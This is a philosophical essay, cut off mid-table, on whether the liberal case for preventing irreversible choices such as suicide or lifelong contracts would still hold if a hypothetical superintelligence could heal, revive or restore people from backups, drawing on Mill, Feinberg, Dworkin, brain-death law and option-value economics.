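# Should Irreversible Choices Still Be Prevented if a Superintelligence Could Undo Them?

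## Why irreversibility has counted as a reason to stop a choice

Paternalism means overriding a person's choice for their own good, by stopping or undoing it against their will. Laws that make motorcyclists wear helmets are the standard example. Philosophers in the liberal tradition mostly distrust such laws because they think adults are entitled to run their own lives, even badly. But many of them are more cautious about allowing irreversible choices, such as suicide, or a lifelong contract if courts enforced it.

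Writers who urged this caution assumed that some losses are permanent. A superintelligence, meaning an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human, might make many of these losses temporary by curing conditions that no doctor can cure, or even by reviving the dead. Whether the caution should then lapse depends on why these writers argued for it, and they had more than one reason.

### Soft and hard paternalism

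In John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought a bystander may seize him and turn him back, since the man does not want to fall into the river. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* uses a version in which the man knows the bridge is unsafe to distinguish two views. Soft paternalists would hold him only long enough to learn whether he understands the danger, and would then let him go on if he does, even to his death. Hard paternalists think it is sometimes right to keep holding him even if he understands the danger.

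Soft paternalism is the view that others may stop a self-harming choice only if it is not voluntary enough. Hard paternalism is the view that they may sometimes stop even a fully voluntary one. A seat-belt law is hard paternalism when it applies to a driver who knows the accident figures and has decided that wearing a belt is too much trouble.

On the soft view, whether others may stop a choice depends on how voluntary it is, meaning how far it is informed, uncoerced, competent and the person's own. The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg was the soft view's most thorough defender, though he thought it hardly counted as paternalism. His *Harm to Self* (1986) describes a man who asks a friend to wake him at five and to ignore his protests. When the man protests at five, the friend may ignore him, because the clear-headed request of the night before was more voluntary than the half-asleep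 protest.

Feinberg also listed factors that count against voluntariness for some legal or moral purposes: incompetence, coercion, manipulation, ignorance, and temporary conditions such as fatigue, drunkenness, strong passion and pain. Hardly any choice is free of all of them, and some choices only make sense when one is present, such as taking an aspirin for a headache. The degree of voluntariness required therefore has to vary from case to case, depending partly on whether the choice is irreversible.

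### Mill on engagements for life

Mill wanted governments to leave people alone in their own affairs partly because he thought most people judge their own interests better than a legislature or an official can. This argument depends on who has the better evidence, and in Book V of *The Principles of Political Economy*, Mill argued that it fails for young children and for people who have lost their reason. He argued that it also fails when someone tries to make a permanent decision now about what will suit them in the distant future.

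The argument is that other people have reason to trust a person's judgment of her own interest when it rests on experience, especially present experience. If a woman stays in a job for ten years when she could have left in any week, her staying is good evidence that the job suits her. If she had signed a contract with no way out, she would have stayed whether the job suited her or not, so her staying would not be evidence that it did. The only evidence for the arrangement would be her original agreement, which she may have given very young and with little idea of what it involved. Mill rated the value of that evidence as "commonly next to null". She judged before she had the experience, and her judgment is "not suffered to be reversed even after experience has condemned it".

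Mill proposed three remedies for lifelong obligations, none of which involves punishment. The law should refuse to enforce obligations that the person was in no position to judge. Where it does enforce a lifelong obligation, it should take every precaution beforehand to see that the parties act with foresight and deliberation. And because the parties cannot release themselves, an impartial authority should be able to release them if they make a good enough case. Mill was thinking mainly of marriage. The last remedy makes an irrevocable commitment revocable, though with some difficulty and at someone else's discretion, so Mill was already relying partly on a way out where he would otherwise have needed prevention.

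The extreme case is a contract by which a person sells himself as a slave. Mill observed in *On Liberty* that such contracts are void in most civilised countries, and he gave two arguments for keeping them void. The first is again about evidence. A free choice suggests that the thing chosen is at least endurable, but a slave's remaining a slave would suggest this only if he could leave at will. The second is about freedom itself. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom cannot require that anyone be "free not to be free", because society leaves people alone for the sake of their liberty, and a man who sells himself uses his liberty to give up all of it from then on.

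Mill thought these reasons applied well beyond slavery. He doubted that any contracts, except those about money or money's worth, should allow "no liberty whatever of retractation". He acknowledged that other people may have built their plans on a promise, and that a marriage may have produced children, but he thought such facts matter much more to what a person ought to do than to what the law should compel. Sun (2025) draws a similar line in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, arguing that consent to the use of one's body is always revocable because it exists partly to protect bodily integrity, while different norms govern consent to the use of one's property.

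The argument from freedom has proved harder to limit than the other argument against the slavery contract. In *Paternalism*, the essay that reopened the subject, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin drew from it the general principle that paternalism is justified only to preserve a wider range of freedom for the person concerned. Dworkin called this principle very narrow, but Feinberg thought it alarmingly wide. Death ends all freedom, so Feinberg saw that the principle would forbid every suicide, along with cigarettes and fried food, which shorten life.

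Feinberg accepted that a sane and benevolent person might really choose slavery, for instance in return for ten million dollars paid in advance to medical research, and that the choice would be that person's to make. But he also gave reasons for courts not to enforce the bargain. Any test of the seller's state of mind would be fallible, and the loss would be total and permanent. The state might therefore be justified in presuming that no such contract is voluntary, on the principle that it is better to refuse a hundred genuine applicants than to enslave one person by mistake. The concern here is that officials may misjudge the chooser, rather than that the chooser is inexperienced.

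### Feinberg's two rules

The same worry motivates two rules of thumb in *Harm to Self* for deciding how voluntary conduct must be before others have to allow it. It must be more voluntary when it is riskier, and also when the harm it risks is more irrevocable.

Feinberg illustrates the rule about risk with two breakfast examples. If a man spreads cherry jam on his toast because he mistakes it for strawberry, nobody may stop him on that account. If he is pouring arsenic on his eggs, a bystander must step in and find out whether he knows what he is doing. If he fully understands, the bystander must stand back. Risk here depends on both how bad the harm would be and how likely it is, so a one-in-five chance of serious injury calls for a less strict test than a one-in-two chance of the same injury.

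The rule about irrevocability has a separate justification, which Feinberg regarded as elementary common sense. Some harms can be reversed, as when doctors cure an illness or people recoup their losses. A bystander who lets a choice go ahead because they wrongly think it is voluntary may later be able to undo a harm of this kind. Because an irrevocable harm can't be undone, the bystander ought to take more care beforehand.

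The rules conflict in some cases of death. An old patient in terrible pain from an incurable disease may lose little by dying, so the rule about risk would allow that patient to choose death on a fairly easy test. But all deaths are equally irrevocable, so the rule about irrevocability sets a minimum strictness for the test. If a bystander knows only that someone is choosing death, the strict test applies until the bystander learns more. Feinberg extended the rule about irrevocability to choices that are irrevocable for practical purposes, such as starting to take an addictive drug.

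Neither rule permits anyone to stop a choice that has passed the test. Feinberg treats irreversibility as a reason to examine the chooser more closely, but not as a reason to intervene once that examination is complete. Arneson disagrees in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*. He imagines Tom, a sane young man who intends to kill himself because he has lost a job or a lover, or because someone else has adopted the rabbit he wanted. Tom knows that he would get over the disappointment, but he has no interest in doing so.

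Perhaps few real people in Tom's position would pass a strict test, but Arneson credits Feinberg with not using that doubt to avoid what his view implies, which is that he has to let Tom die if the choice is voluntary enough. Arneson would not let him die, because he thinks the opportunity of a life is too valuable to throw away in a sulk. His objection is about how much Tom would lose, not about errors in judging Tom's state of mind.

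### Dworkin's insurance policy

Dworkin argues that because people know they are sometimes ignorant, frightened or weak-willed, it would be prudent for them to agree in advance to "social insurance policies" against their own worst decisions. He means decisions that are far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible, and he insists that each condition matters. Learning chess is hard to reverse, since the time spent on it may never be regained, but nobody needs insurance against it. Even heroin might leave an addict's plans largely intact if it were cheap and plentiful, so Dworkin suspected that the argument covers less than it first appears to. It is strongest where a choice would destroy the ability to make reasoned choices afterwards.

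On Dworkin's account, irreversibility justifies a delay. He thought rational people would refuse an outright ban on suicide but accept an enforced waiting period, like the one some laws impose on couples who file for divorce. He even imagined, as a far-fetched possibility, a Suicide Board of a psychologist and a member picked by the applicant. The Board would have to meet the applicant and discuss the decision, but the applicant would not need its approval.

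*Paediatric Preference Prediction*, which deals with medical decisions for children, treats irreversibility as a reason for concern separate from how serious the consequences are. It also notes that courts have sometimes overridden a young person's refusal of a transplant or blood transfusion, even when the patient had the capacity to decide. But these refusals are both grave and irreversible, so we cannot tell from the cases how much irreversibility would count by itself.

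### What irreversibility does

An irreversible harm is worse than a temporary one because it lasts longer, as a leg that never mends is worse than one that mends in six weeks. Arneson makes this kind of objection about Tom, whose death would deprive him of all the years in which he would have forgotten the rabbit. On this view, irreversibility is part of how bad a harm is, so Feinberg's rule about risk would take account of it even without his other rule.

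Irreversibility can also stop people from learning from a mistake or acting on what they learn. Opponents of paternalism often argue that people should be free to learn from their mistakes, but *The harm principle, personal identity and identity-relative paternalism* points out that a fatal error offers little to learn from. Mill's lifelong contractor learns that she made a mistake but cannot act on it. In both cases, the process that was supposed to make the person the best judge of her own interest fails.

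Finally, someone who wrongly allows an irreversible choice cannot correct the mistake. Suppose a passer-by believes a drunk man who says he knows how deep the river is, and the man drowns. The passer-by cannot ask him again when he is sober. If the passer-by had wrongly held him back for the night, an apology the next morning would have repaired most of the harm. This is Feinberg's reason for the stricter test. It also explains Dworkin's waiting period, since a person who was right to want to die can still do so after the wait.

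All three reasons are present in most deaths, which may be why writers on paternalism seldom distinguish them. But some can be present without the others. When the old patient in pain dies, little good may be lost, yet a doctor who misread the patient's consent can never correct the error. A man who spends ten years in the wrong career loses a great deal, but he finds out and can change course.

### The supposition

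Suppose a superintelligence could heal injuries and diseases that are now incurable, revive the dead, recover a person from a backup (a stored record of their mind), and repair damage to property and surroundings. Each would be a restoration, a later act that returns a person or thing to its earlier state. These restorations affect the three reasons to different degrees.

When someone heals from a harmful choice, the harm is shorter, she can act on what she has learned, and a bystander who misjudged her choice can make up for some of the error. None of this is possible for someone who has died and can't be revived. Revival would make death a temporary absence instead of a permanent loss. A revived man who remembered choosing to die could learn from that choice as he might from any other, and whoever had let him die could ask him again whether he had meant it.

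Recovery from a backup is a stranger case. If the backup was made before the choice, the person who wakes remembers neither making it nor how it turned out. Assuming this is the same person, the harm is over and the intervener has corrected the misjudgment. But the chooser knows about the choice only from what others say, and might make it again. Repair is simpler. A man who burns down his house on a whim is alive to regret it whether or not the house is rebuilt. Rebuilding it mainly shortens his loss and keeps his neighbour's failure to stop him from being a lasting mistake.

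None of these powers would help the woman bound by Mill's irrevocable contract, because she doesn't need to be healed or revived. She needs someone with the authority to release her, so a superintelligence could help only if it had that authority or could persuade the people who did.

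## What it means to say that a harm can be reversed

Deep brain stimulation treats some brain disorders by sending current from an implanted device through electrodes in the patient's brain. Doctors use it widely for Parkinson's disease, and researchers are trying it on depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder and anorexia when other treatments have failed. The main surgical alternative is lesioning, which destroys a small area of brain tissue. When Pugh's *No going back?* (2019) examined how doctors choose between the two, nobody had published a comparison of them for psychiatric disorders. Supporters of stimulation therefore relied heavily on the fact that doctors can switch off the current and remove the device, but cannot restore tissue destroyed by lesioning.

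Devan Stahl and colleagues had argued shortly before that stimulation is less reversible than its supporters claim. Inserting the electrodes can permanently damage tissue, and they concluded that psychiatric stimulation should carry the same legal safeguards as other psychiatric brain surgery. Post-mortem studies have also found small amounts of scarring. Some patients with movement disorders kept part of the benefit when the current stopped after more than four and a half years of stimulation, perhaps because their brains had reorganised. Two patients who had the treatment for chronic pain developed epilepsy.

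Pugh accepts that stimulation has some irreversible effects, but argues that the reversibility of a whole procedure is a matter of degree, which depends on how many of its effects can be undone and how much those effects matter. Minor surgery and amputation both have permanent effects, but nobody treats a scar as being as grave as the loss of a limb. Stahl and colleagues would need to show that the irreversible effects of stimulation matter as much as those of lesioning, and Pugh thinks they never tried. The scarring from stimulation has done no obvious harm to the many Parkinson's patients who have it. Pugh admits that this is only a partial answer, since nobody yet has good evidence about long-term effects.

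Nobody can undo the fact that a patient has had a procedure. Pugh sets this aside as trivial because doctors want to know what they can still change. But Pugh also notes that the past can matter to how well a life goes. A patient who started a successful treatment a year ago has had a better year than she would have without it, and stopping the treatment now will not take that year away. A bad year cannot be taken away either. The interim loss is what a person suffers or misses between being harmed and being restored. Restoration can stop this loss from growing but cannot remove it.

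### Temporary changes and controlled ones

Pugh's short companion piece, *Reversibility, Colds, and Neurosurgery*, uses the common cold to test what "reversible" means. In its example, a friend tells someone in bed with a headache and a temperature not to worry, because the effects of a cold are entirely reversible. The patient might reasonably ask the friend to reverse them now. The friend can bring water and paracetamol, but the cold will end when the immune system has dealt with it.

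A cold is reversible only in the sense that it does not last, because nobody can decide whether and when it ends. Pugh calls reversibility with that kind of control "full-blooded", and a plainer name for it is controlled reversibility. In deep brain stimulation, the effects that depend on the current are reversible in this way, at least in the short term. Some of the damage from inserting the electrodes may heal by itself, but nobody can control when that happens.

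Reversibility is not clearly an advantage if only the patient's well-being counts. Permanence makes a harm worse but a benefit better, and a successful lesion would spare the patient a lifetime of maintaining a device. Pugh finds a stronger argument in autonomy. A patient with a stimulator can find out how the treatment affects her and decide repeatedly whether to continue. She may have accepted a known risk of a side effect, then discover that she would have refused the treatment had she known the side effect would occur. Unlike Mill's lifelong contractor, she can act on that discovery by stopping the treatment.

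Control also helps with choices whose results nobody can imagine beforehand. The philosopher Laurie Paul calls an experience transformative if it is radically new to a person and changes her in a fundamental way. It is hard to see how she could give informed consent to such an experience, since she cannot know what she is agreeing to. Leentjens and colleagues described a Dutch patient with Parkinson's disease who became manic under stimulation and was no longer competent to make decisions. Without stimulation his mind was clear, but he could barely move. He had to choose between living in a nursing home with the stimulation off and in a psychiatric ward with it on. Because the mania stopped when the stimulation did, he could decide while competent and after experiencing both conditions, and he chose to have it on.

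This case also shows that the person who lives with a change may not be the one who controls it. The patient was in no state to decide while he was manic, so he depended on other people to interrupt the stimulation and ask him. A dead person would depend on others completely. A superintelligence might be able to revive a man whenever it chose, which would make his death reversible in Pugh's stronger sense, but the man himself would have no control over whether it was reversed.

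### Sunstein's two conceptions

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) examines what environmentalists mean when they call a harm irreversible. He concludes that any act is irreversible if someone describes it narrowly enough. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, the afternoon is gone, and a couple who divorce have still been married for those years. The line between what people can and can't reverse also isn't always sharp. A lost forest may grow again at great expense, so it is often more useful to ask how much a reversal would cost than whether it is possible. Permanence alone isn't a reason for alarm either. Losing wisdom teeth is permanent, for example, but people don't take special precautions to prevent it.

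Sunstein suggests that people who worry about irreversible harm have one of two more specific concerns. The first is option value, the value of keeping a possibility open while learning more. He takes this idea from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who imagined officials deciding whether to let loggers clear a virgin redwood forest. If the officials do not yet know what the forest is worth but expect to find out, and cannot restore it once it is cleared, they should be willing to pay something to wait.

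Suppose, to use invented numbers, that logging the forest now would bring in 10 million dollars. In ten years the officials will learn whether the standing forest is worth 16 million or nothing, and each is equally likely. The standing forest is therefore worth 8 million on average, less than they would get by logging it now. Waiting is worth more than either, because they can keep the forest if it proves valuable and otherwise log it for perhaps 9 million after the delay. That averages 12.5 million, the midpoint of 16 and 9. If they could restore the forest instantly and for free, they would have no reason to wait, because they could take the 10 million now and restore the forest later if it turned out to be worth having.

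Sunstein thinks option value fits climate change best. Some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so cutting emissions early keeps open the possibility of limiting the damage if it proves severe. But precautions can be irreversible too. A country can't recover the money it spends on cutting emissions, and replacing coal with nuclear power brings other lasting risks. Officials therefore have to compare the possible permanent losses from acting early with those from waiting.

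The other concern is the loss of something unique. Sunstein's example is the extinction of a species. People who grieve for the last tiger would not think that money or another animal had made up for its death. Tigers can be irreplaceable in this sense without being infinitely valuable, since people will pay only so much to protect them. Sunstein also cites the political philosopher Robert Goodin, who argues that an artificial watercourse along the same route is not an adequate replacement for a wild river if people value the river partly for its origin and history.

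A superintelligence would affect these two concerns differently. Option value shrinks as restoration becomes easier, quicker and more certain, and in the forest example it disappears. But a perfect copy of an ancient forest would still be a new forest, and people who valued the old one for its age would still have lost it. Restoring a person from a backup would involve the same kind of loss unless the restored person is the one who died.

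### "Cannot return" and "will not return"

Most people would give death as their example of a change nobody can undo. Doctors and lawyers have already had to decide what "nobody can undo" means, because technology has repeatedly changed what medicine can undo. Before the 1950s, a person whose brain failed soon stopped breathing, and then the heart stopped too. Mechanical ventilators could keep the heart and lungs working after the brain had failed, so it was no longer obvious whether such a patient was alive.

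The Uniform Determination of Death Act of 1980 is an American model law that most states adopted with few or no changes. *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act* (Bernat, 2023) quotes its wording, under which a person is dead after either "irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions" or "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". Doctors must determine death by accepted medical standards, but the Act does not define "irreversible".

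Even "cessation" is ambiguous. In *Inconsistency between the circulatory and the brain criteria of death*, Molina-Pérez, Bernat and Dalle Ave point out that under the Act, a patient whose heart has failed is alive if a machine keeps the blood circulating, but a patient whose brain has failed is dead even if a machine does some of the brain's work, such as maintaining breathing. If machine-supported functions never counted, some fully conscious patients would be classed as dead, and if they always counted, some people whose brains have been entirely destroyed might be classed as alive.

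Bernat, a neurologist who has written about the definition of death since 1981, separates two meanings of "irreversible". A function has stopped irreversibly, in the strict sense, if nobody can restore it with the technology available. It has stopped permanently if nobody will restore it, which means that it will not restart by itself and doctors will not try to restart it. (Pugh uses "permanent" differently, for a change from which there is no going back.)

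Doctors have long relied on the weaker standard. Suppose a terminally ill woman has refused resuscitation in advance. When her heart and breathing stop, her doctor can declare her dead immediately, without showing that nobody could restart her heart. To show that, the doctor would have to try to resuscitate her and fail, possibly even with extracorporeal membrane oxygenation, in which a machine outside the body adds oxygen to the blood and circulates it. In a few cases this has sustained patients for several days until their hearts began to beat again. The doctor knows only that nobody will try to resuscitate the woman, because she refused it.

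The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* uses the same machine to show that "cannot" can describe three different situations. The hospital may not have the machine, the patient may have refused it, which would make using it wrong, or the patient may want it but the doctors know it would make no difference. Doctors could say in all three cases that the patient "cannot" be brought back, though a better-equipped hospital could change the first and a different decision by the patient could change the second.

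The distinction has practical consequences in organ donation after circulatory death. Doctors withdraw life support, the patient's heart stops, and surgeons wait, usually for five minutes, before removing any organs. The wait is meant to rule out autoresuscitation, in which the heart restarts without help. Doctors might still be able to restart the heart after that. By Bernat's account, the donor's circulation has stopped permanently at this point but not yet irreversibly, so the donor would still be legally alive under a strict reading of the Act. The number of these donors in the United States rose from 943 in 2010 to 7,283 in 2024, when they made up 43 per cent of all deceased donors, according to the national transplant network (OPTN, 2026).

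The strict reading of the Act may never have been intended. Alexander Capron, who directed the staff of the presidential commission that helped to develop it, told Bernat that its drafters had used "irreversible" and "permanent" interchangeably without noticing the difference, and had meant "permanent".

### Whether "will not" is enough

Critics think this weaker standard confuses a good time to declare death with death itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection of Marquis and others that practical considerations can explain why doctors choose to declare someone dead, but cannot make it true. Whether the person is dead depends partly on the laws of nature. For example, two patients' hearts may have stopped five minutes ago, leaving their bodies in the same condition. One has refused resuscitation, and a team is on its way to resuscitate the other. By the "will not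 return" test, only the first is dead, although there is no physical difference between them. Nair-Collins adds that the people applying the test may have serious conflicts of interest, which is an understandable worry when the patient is an organ donor.

Bernat argues that proving strict irreversibility is often impossible or undesirable. Doctors would have to try to resuscitate people who had refused resuscitation, or whom it could not help, just to establish that they were dead. Lizza, like McGee and Gardiner, defends a more relative notion of irreversibility, in which circumstances as well as physical possibility can affect whether a condition counts as reversible. McGee and Gardiner also argue that a body deteriorates gradually, with no sudden change from life to death, and if they are right, somebody has to choose where to draw the line between the two.

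Parent and Turi (2020), in *Death's Troubled Relationship With the Law*, want the law to adopt "permanent", partly because patients have reason to distrust doctors who do not follow the statute's wording. But they would require doctors to be able to show that restarting the lost functions would not have restored anything meaningful, such as the ability to interact consciously with the world. They acknowledge a risk of circular reasoning, in which the patient is dead because treatment won't help, and treatment won't help because the patient is dead.

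The critics seem right that a doctor's intentions cannot determine whether a body is alive or dead. In an ordinary hospital, though, the error is small, because it only means declaring death a little early. Brain cells survive only a limited time without oxygen, so if nobody restores the patient's circulation, reviving the patient soon becomes impossible.

A newer procedure, normothermic regional perfusion, makes the problem harder to dismiss. Surgeons wait for the declaration of death, block the arteries to the brain, and then restart circulation in other parts of the body to keep the organs healthy. Smith (2026), in *New Rule Lets Doctors Cause Brain Death to Harvest Patients' Organs*, an opinion piece on an advocacy site, objects that if surgeons can restart the heart, the donor was not dead, and that blocking the arteries kills the donor. People who think death is the death of the brain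 can reply that the brain's own circulation never returns. That reply depends on keeping blood out of the brain, and OPTN's *Ensuring Safety and Reliability in Normothermic Regional Perfusion Protocols* (2025) acknowledged verified cases in which blood had reached it again, though it called them extremely rare.

American law has not resolved the matter. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, began revising the Act in 2021. Its June 2023 draft, the *Determination of Death Act* (2023), offered "irreversible" and "permanent" as alternatives. Scientific American reported that the commission paused the work indefinitely that autumn because it feared that people's views about death were too diverse for states to adopt a new version widely. *By Statute or by Common Law?* (Thumma, Weeks and Farahany, 2024), written by the leaders of the drafting committee, confirmed the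 pause. The model Act therefore still uses the word "irreversible", while doctors continue to apply the weaker standard to patients whose hearts have stopped. Whether that standard should also apply when doctors diagnose death from the brain remains unsettled.

Transplant guidance has become more specific. The network's existing policy required a waiting period but did not specify its length. In August 2026 a committee asked the OPTN board to approve a minimum of five minutes. HRSA's *Update on Normothermic Regional Perfusion*, a message from the network's president, recommended that surgeons performing regional perfusion cut and drain the arteries leading to the brain as well as block them, so that no pressure could push blood into the brain. These recommendations were not yet formal policy, although Smith calls the measure a rule. *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'*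 (Stein, 2026) reported in November that bioethicists still had troubling questions about the new guidelines.

### If anyone could be revived

Suppose that a superintelligence could revive anyone, from a body or from a backup. If death requires that a person cannot return, nobody would be dead while that power lasted. This conclusion has some common sense behind it because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if something could still be done for a person, that person seems to still exist and need treatment. But it would also mean that a man whose body burned to ash a century ago was a patient awaiting treatment if someone had kept his backup.

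If death requires only that a person will not return, the man may well be dead, but that would depend on what the superintelligence does later. If two patients with identical backups died on the same afternoon and the superintelligence later revived only one of them, that alone would make one death temporary and the other permanent.

In hospitals, whether a death is permanent already depends on what the doctors intend, but only until the patient's brain decays. A well-kept backup need not decay, so a decision not to revive someone could still be changed centuries later. Nobody at the deathbed could know that the death was permanent without knowing what the superintelligence would do for as long as the backup survived. Deleting the last backup would make the death permanent if there were no other means of revival.

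Parent and Turi's condition would not be met either. They accept "permanent" as the standard because, in the cases they have in mind, restarting the patient's functions would restore nothing meaningful. A superintelligence could restore a conscious life, so it would need some other reason to leave a person dead. The most obvious reason is that the person had refused revival, as the terminally ill woman refused resuscitation.

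For Feinberg's rule about irrevocability, the superintelligence's policy on reviving people matters more than its ability to revive them. Suppose a woman sees her neighbour about to swallow poison. If she knows that the superintelligence revives everyone within a day, a mistake about her neighbour's state of mind will be fairly easy to correct. If it never revives people who have killed themselves, a mistake is as final as it is now, and she should apply the strict test of voluntariness that Feinberg would require today. If it revives only those whose choice was not voluntary enough, it might correct her mistake, but only if it judges her neighbour's choice correctly. If she doesn't know its policy, she has no good reason to relax the test.

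Calling a choice reversible therefore leaves out who can reverse it and what reversing it would take. The table compares five choices on these points. It describes the first three as they are now, and the last two as they would be if someone could restore a person from a backup.

| Choice | Can anyone undo it? | Who can undo it? | What would it cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting a tattoo | Usually, at least in large part | A clinic, at the wearer's request | Money, some pain, and perhaps a faint mark |
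| Sterilisation | Sometimes | A surgeon, at the patient's request | Another operation, which may fail, and any years in which the patient wanted a child and could not have one |
| Having a brain implant | The effects of the current, largely; scarring and some long-term changes, perhaps not | The patient together with the doctors | The return of the symptoms, and further surgery if the device comes out |
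| Dying with a backup | Yes, if the restored person is the same person | Whoever controls the backup and the means of restoration, but never the dead person | The time missed, and all memories formed since the backup |
| Deleting the only backup | During life, a new backup can replace it; after death, nothing can, unless there is another means of revival | During life, whoever can make a new backup; after death, nobody | During life, the loss of the earlier record; after death, the loss of the person |

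## The case for permitting more when harm can be undone

Suppose a surgeon refuses to sterilise a 22-year-old woman. He accepts that she is competent and has thought about it for years. His only reason is that she might want children later and a second operation might fail to restore her fertility. If a superintelligence could restore it in an afternoon whenever she asked, he would no longer have that reason, and he ought to operate unless he had another.

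The same permissive argument applies to every choice that people prevent because a mistake could not be corrected. It does not depend on the choice being a good one. Liberals presume that adults may run their own lives, and they treat irreversible choices as an exception. Once a choice can be undone, the reason for the exception is gone, and anyone who still wants to interfere needs a different reason. Dworkin thought the authorities should always bear the burden of showing exactly what harm a paternalistic law would prevent and how probable that harm was. If their only argument was that the harm would be permanent, they could not meet that burden once the harm could be undone.

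### Servitude with a way out

The philosopher C. L. Ten reached a similar conclusion about slavery contracts without imagining any new technology. In *Weak Paternalism*, on The Victorian Web, he notes that Mill had no objection to ordinary contracts, even though people give up some freedom whenever they sign one. Mill would even have left Mormon polygamy alone, though he thought it violated the principle of liberty, because the women had agreed to marry. A loss of freedom therefore can't be enough to void a contract. Ten concludes that slavery is different because the slave gives up his freedom completely and permanently.

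Ten imagines a man who sells himself for life and comes to hate it after a few years. His health is suffering, he refuses to work, and his owner asks the courts to force him. If they do, they help one person harm another who no longer consents. Ten suggests that courts that refuse to enforce such a contract are preventing harm to others, which Mill always allowed, so they are not being paternalistic.

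But suppose a slavery contract came up for renewal often and limited what the owner could demand without the slave's present consent. Ten thinks courts should enforce this one, because the slave has regular chances to leave and the contract is not radically different from others that restrict freedom. The slave could keep renewing it until he died. Pérez Salazar, in *Mill on Slavery, Property Rights and Paternalism*, takes Ten's view to be that people may make mistakes but may not give up the chance to correct them.

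Mill may have been stricter. Pérez Salazar quotes Mill's 1871 letter to the American economist Henry George about Chinese labourers who came to the United States under contracts binding them to a particular employer. Although these contracts ran for a fixed term, Mill called them a form of slavery and wanted to make it a crime to enter into them. But the labourers could not leave before the term ended, so the letter is better evidence of his view of long terms than of frequent renewals.

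Ten's principle clearly supports the woman who wants to be sterilised, since she could ask for her fertility back at any time. It gives less support to a man who wants to die and has a backup, because he could not reconsider at a renewal date unless someone else revived him first and asked.

Ten also considers an argument for hard paternalism that restoration would weaken. A person needs some minimum of physical and mental powers to develop in any direction, so stopping him from destroying those powers might help his development more than it hinders it. Mill's reply was that only the person can judge whether his motive is worth the risk. A defender of restoration can more easily reply that a climber who breaks his neck and recovers fully has his powers back.

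### Paying to keep an option open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, gave economists a way to measure how much caution an irreversible decision deserves. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, restate this two-period model. In the first period, officials know what they would gain by developing a piece of land now. They don't yet know whether development will be a benefit or a burden in the second period, but they will find out before making that period's decision. They can develop more land later, but they can never restore land once it is developed.

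An official who relies on today's averages and forgets that she will know more later undervalues waiting. Economists call the amount she leaves out quasi-option value. It is the value of waiting when she can learn and act on what she learns, minus its value when she must decide on present information.

In the redwood example, waiting was worth 12.5 million dollars because the officials would learn the standing forest's value before they decided. If they would never learn it, waiting would be worth only the 9 million they could get by logging in ten years. The difference, 3.5 million, is the quasi-option value. It makes waiting better than logging now for 10 million, but it would not if logging now brought in 13 million. Arrow and Fisher claimed that irreversibility reduces the benefits of acting, which officials should then weigh against the costs as usual, not that people should avoid every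 irreversible act.

Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, turned this idea into a rule for regulators, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. When a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or how likely it is, they should act now to keep open the option of preventing it later. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes this as paying a premium to "freeze the status quo" while new information comes in. The premium can also be a temporary loss of liberty, as in Dworkin's proposal that the law make a suicidal man wait.

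The permissive argument reverses this reasoning. Sunstein mentions that people might pay for the right to buy a share for $50 in six months. Nobody would pay for that right if everyone already had it permanently. Similarly, officials have no reason to pay to keep the option of preserving a forest if logging can't take that option away.

Logging now can be the better choice even if restoration costs money. Suppose the officials could log the forest now and restore it in ten years for k million dollars if it proved valuable. They would receive 10 million now and have an even chance of a forest worth 16 million less the cost of restoring it, for an average of 18 − k/2 million. This beats the 12.5 million from waiting whenever k is below 11. They should therefore log now even if restoration would cost slightly more than the logging brings in, because there is an even chance they won't need it.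 This assumes that nobody misses the forest in the meantime and that the restored forest is as good as the old one.

The result fits the common intuition that people should be more careful about losing something for good than about losing something they can recreate. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* starts from this intuition and adds that delay brings no benefit if the uncertainty will never go away. A waiting period in which the chooser learns nothing is therefore hard to defend on these grounds, even when the choice is final.

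Fisher and Hanemann also discuss cases in which people can learn only by acting. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells off the California coast to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. This strengthens the case for some development, even if it is irreversible. Many personal choices are similar. A man can't find out what it is like to be a monk by putting off the decision. He can act on what he learns only if his vows aren't binding for life, so reversibility gives others a positive reason to let him try.

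That reason has limits. Fisher and Hanemann think that scientists can usually answer environmental questions through research without any development, and that where development is necessary, they may learn as much from a little of it as from a lot. Similarly, the man could talk to monks or stay at the monastery for a month.

### A worked example

Suppose a man wants to take an untested drug that he hopes will improve his memory. Let m be the chance that his choice is a mistake, in which case the drug will destroy his ability to form new memories. Let L be the loss if the damage is permanent, i the interim loss if he is later restored, and r the chance that restoration works. The expected loss from letting him take the drug is

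m[(1 − r)L + ri]

If the choice is a mistake, restoration fails with probability 1 − r, and he suffers the permanent loss. If restoration succeeds, he suffers only the interim loss.

Stopping him will also make him resentful and, if the drug would have worked, deprive him of its benefit. Dworkin's examples suggest how much the burden of being stopped can vary. A seat-belt law hardly affects anyone's enjoyment of driving, whereas a ban on mountaineering could take away an activity central to someone's life.

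Suppose overriding him counts as a loss of 10. By this calculation, others should stop him if the expected loss from permitting the choice is greater than 10. Let m be 0.3, L be 100 and i be 5. If restoration is impossible, the expected loss is 30, so they should stop him. If restoration works 99 per cent of the time, the expected loss falls to about 1.8, so they should let him go ahead. The verdict changes when r, the probability that restoration works, is about 0.70.

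Now suppose restoration takes years, or the man will be in great distress until it happens, so that the interim loss is 40. Even if restoration works 99 per cent of the time, the expected loss is about 12.2, and they should stop him after all. Perfectly reliable restoration would only reduce the expected loss to 12, so better technology would not change this unless it made the wait shorter or less distressing.

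| Chance that restoration works (r) | Expected loss when i = 5 | Verdict | Expected loss when i = 40 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | Override | 30 | Override |
| 0.5 | 15.8 | Override | 21 | Override |
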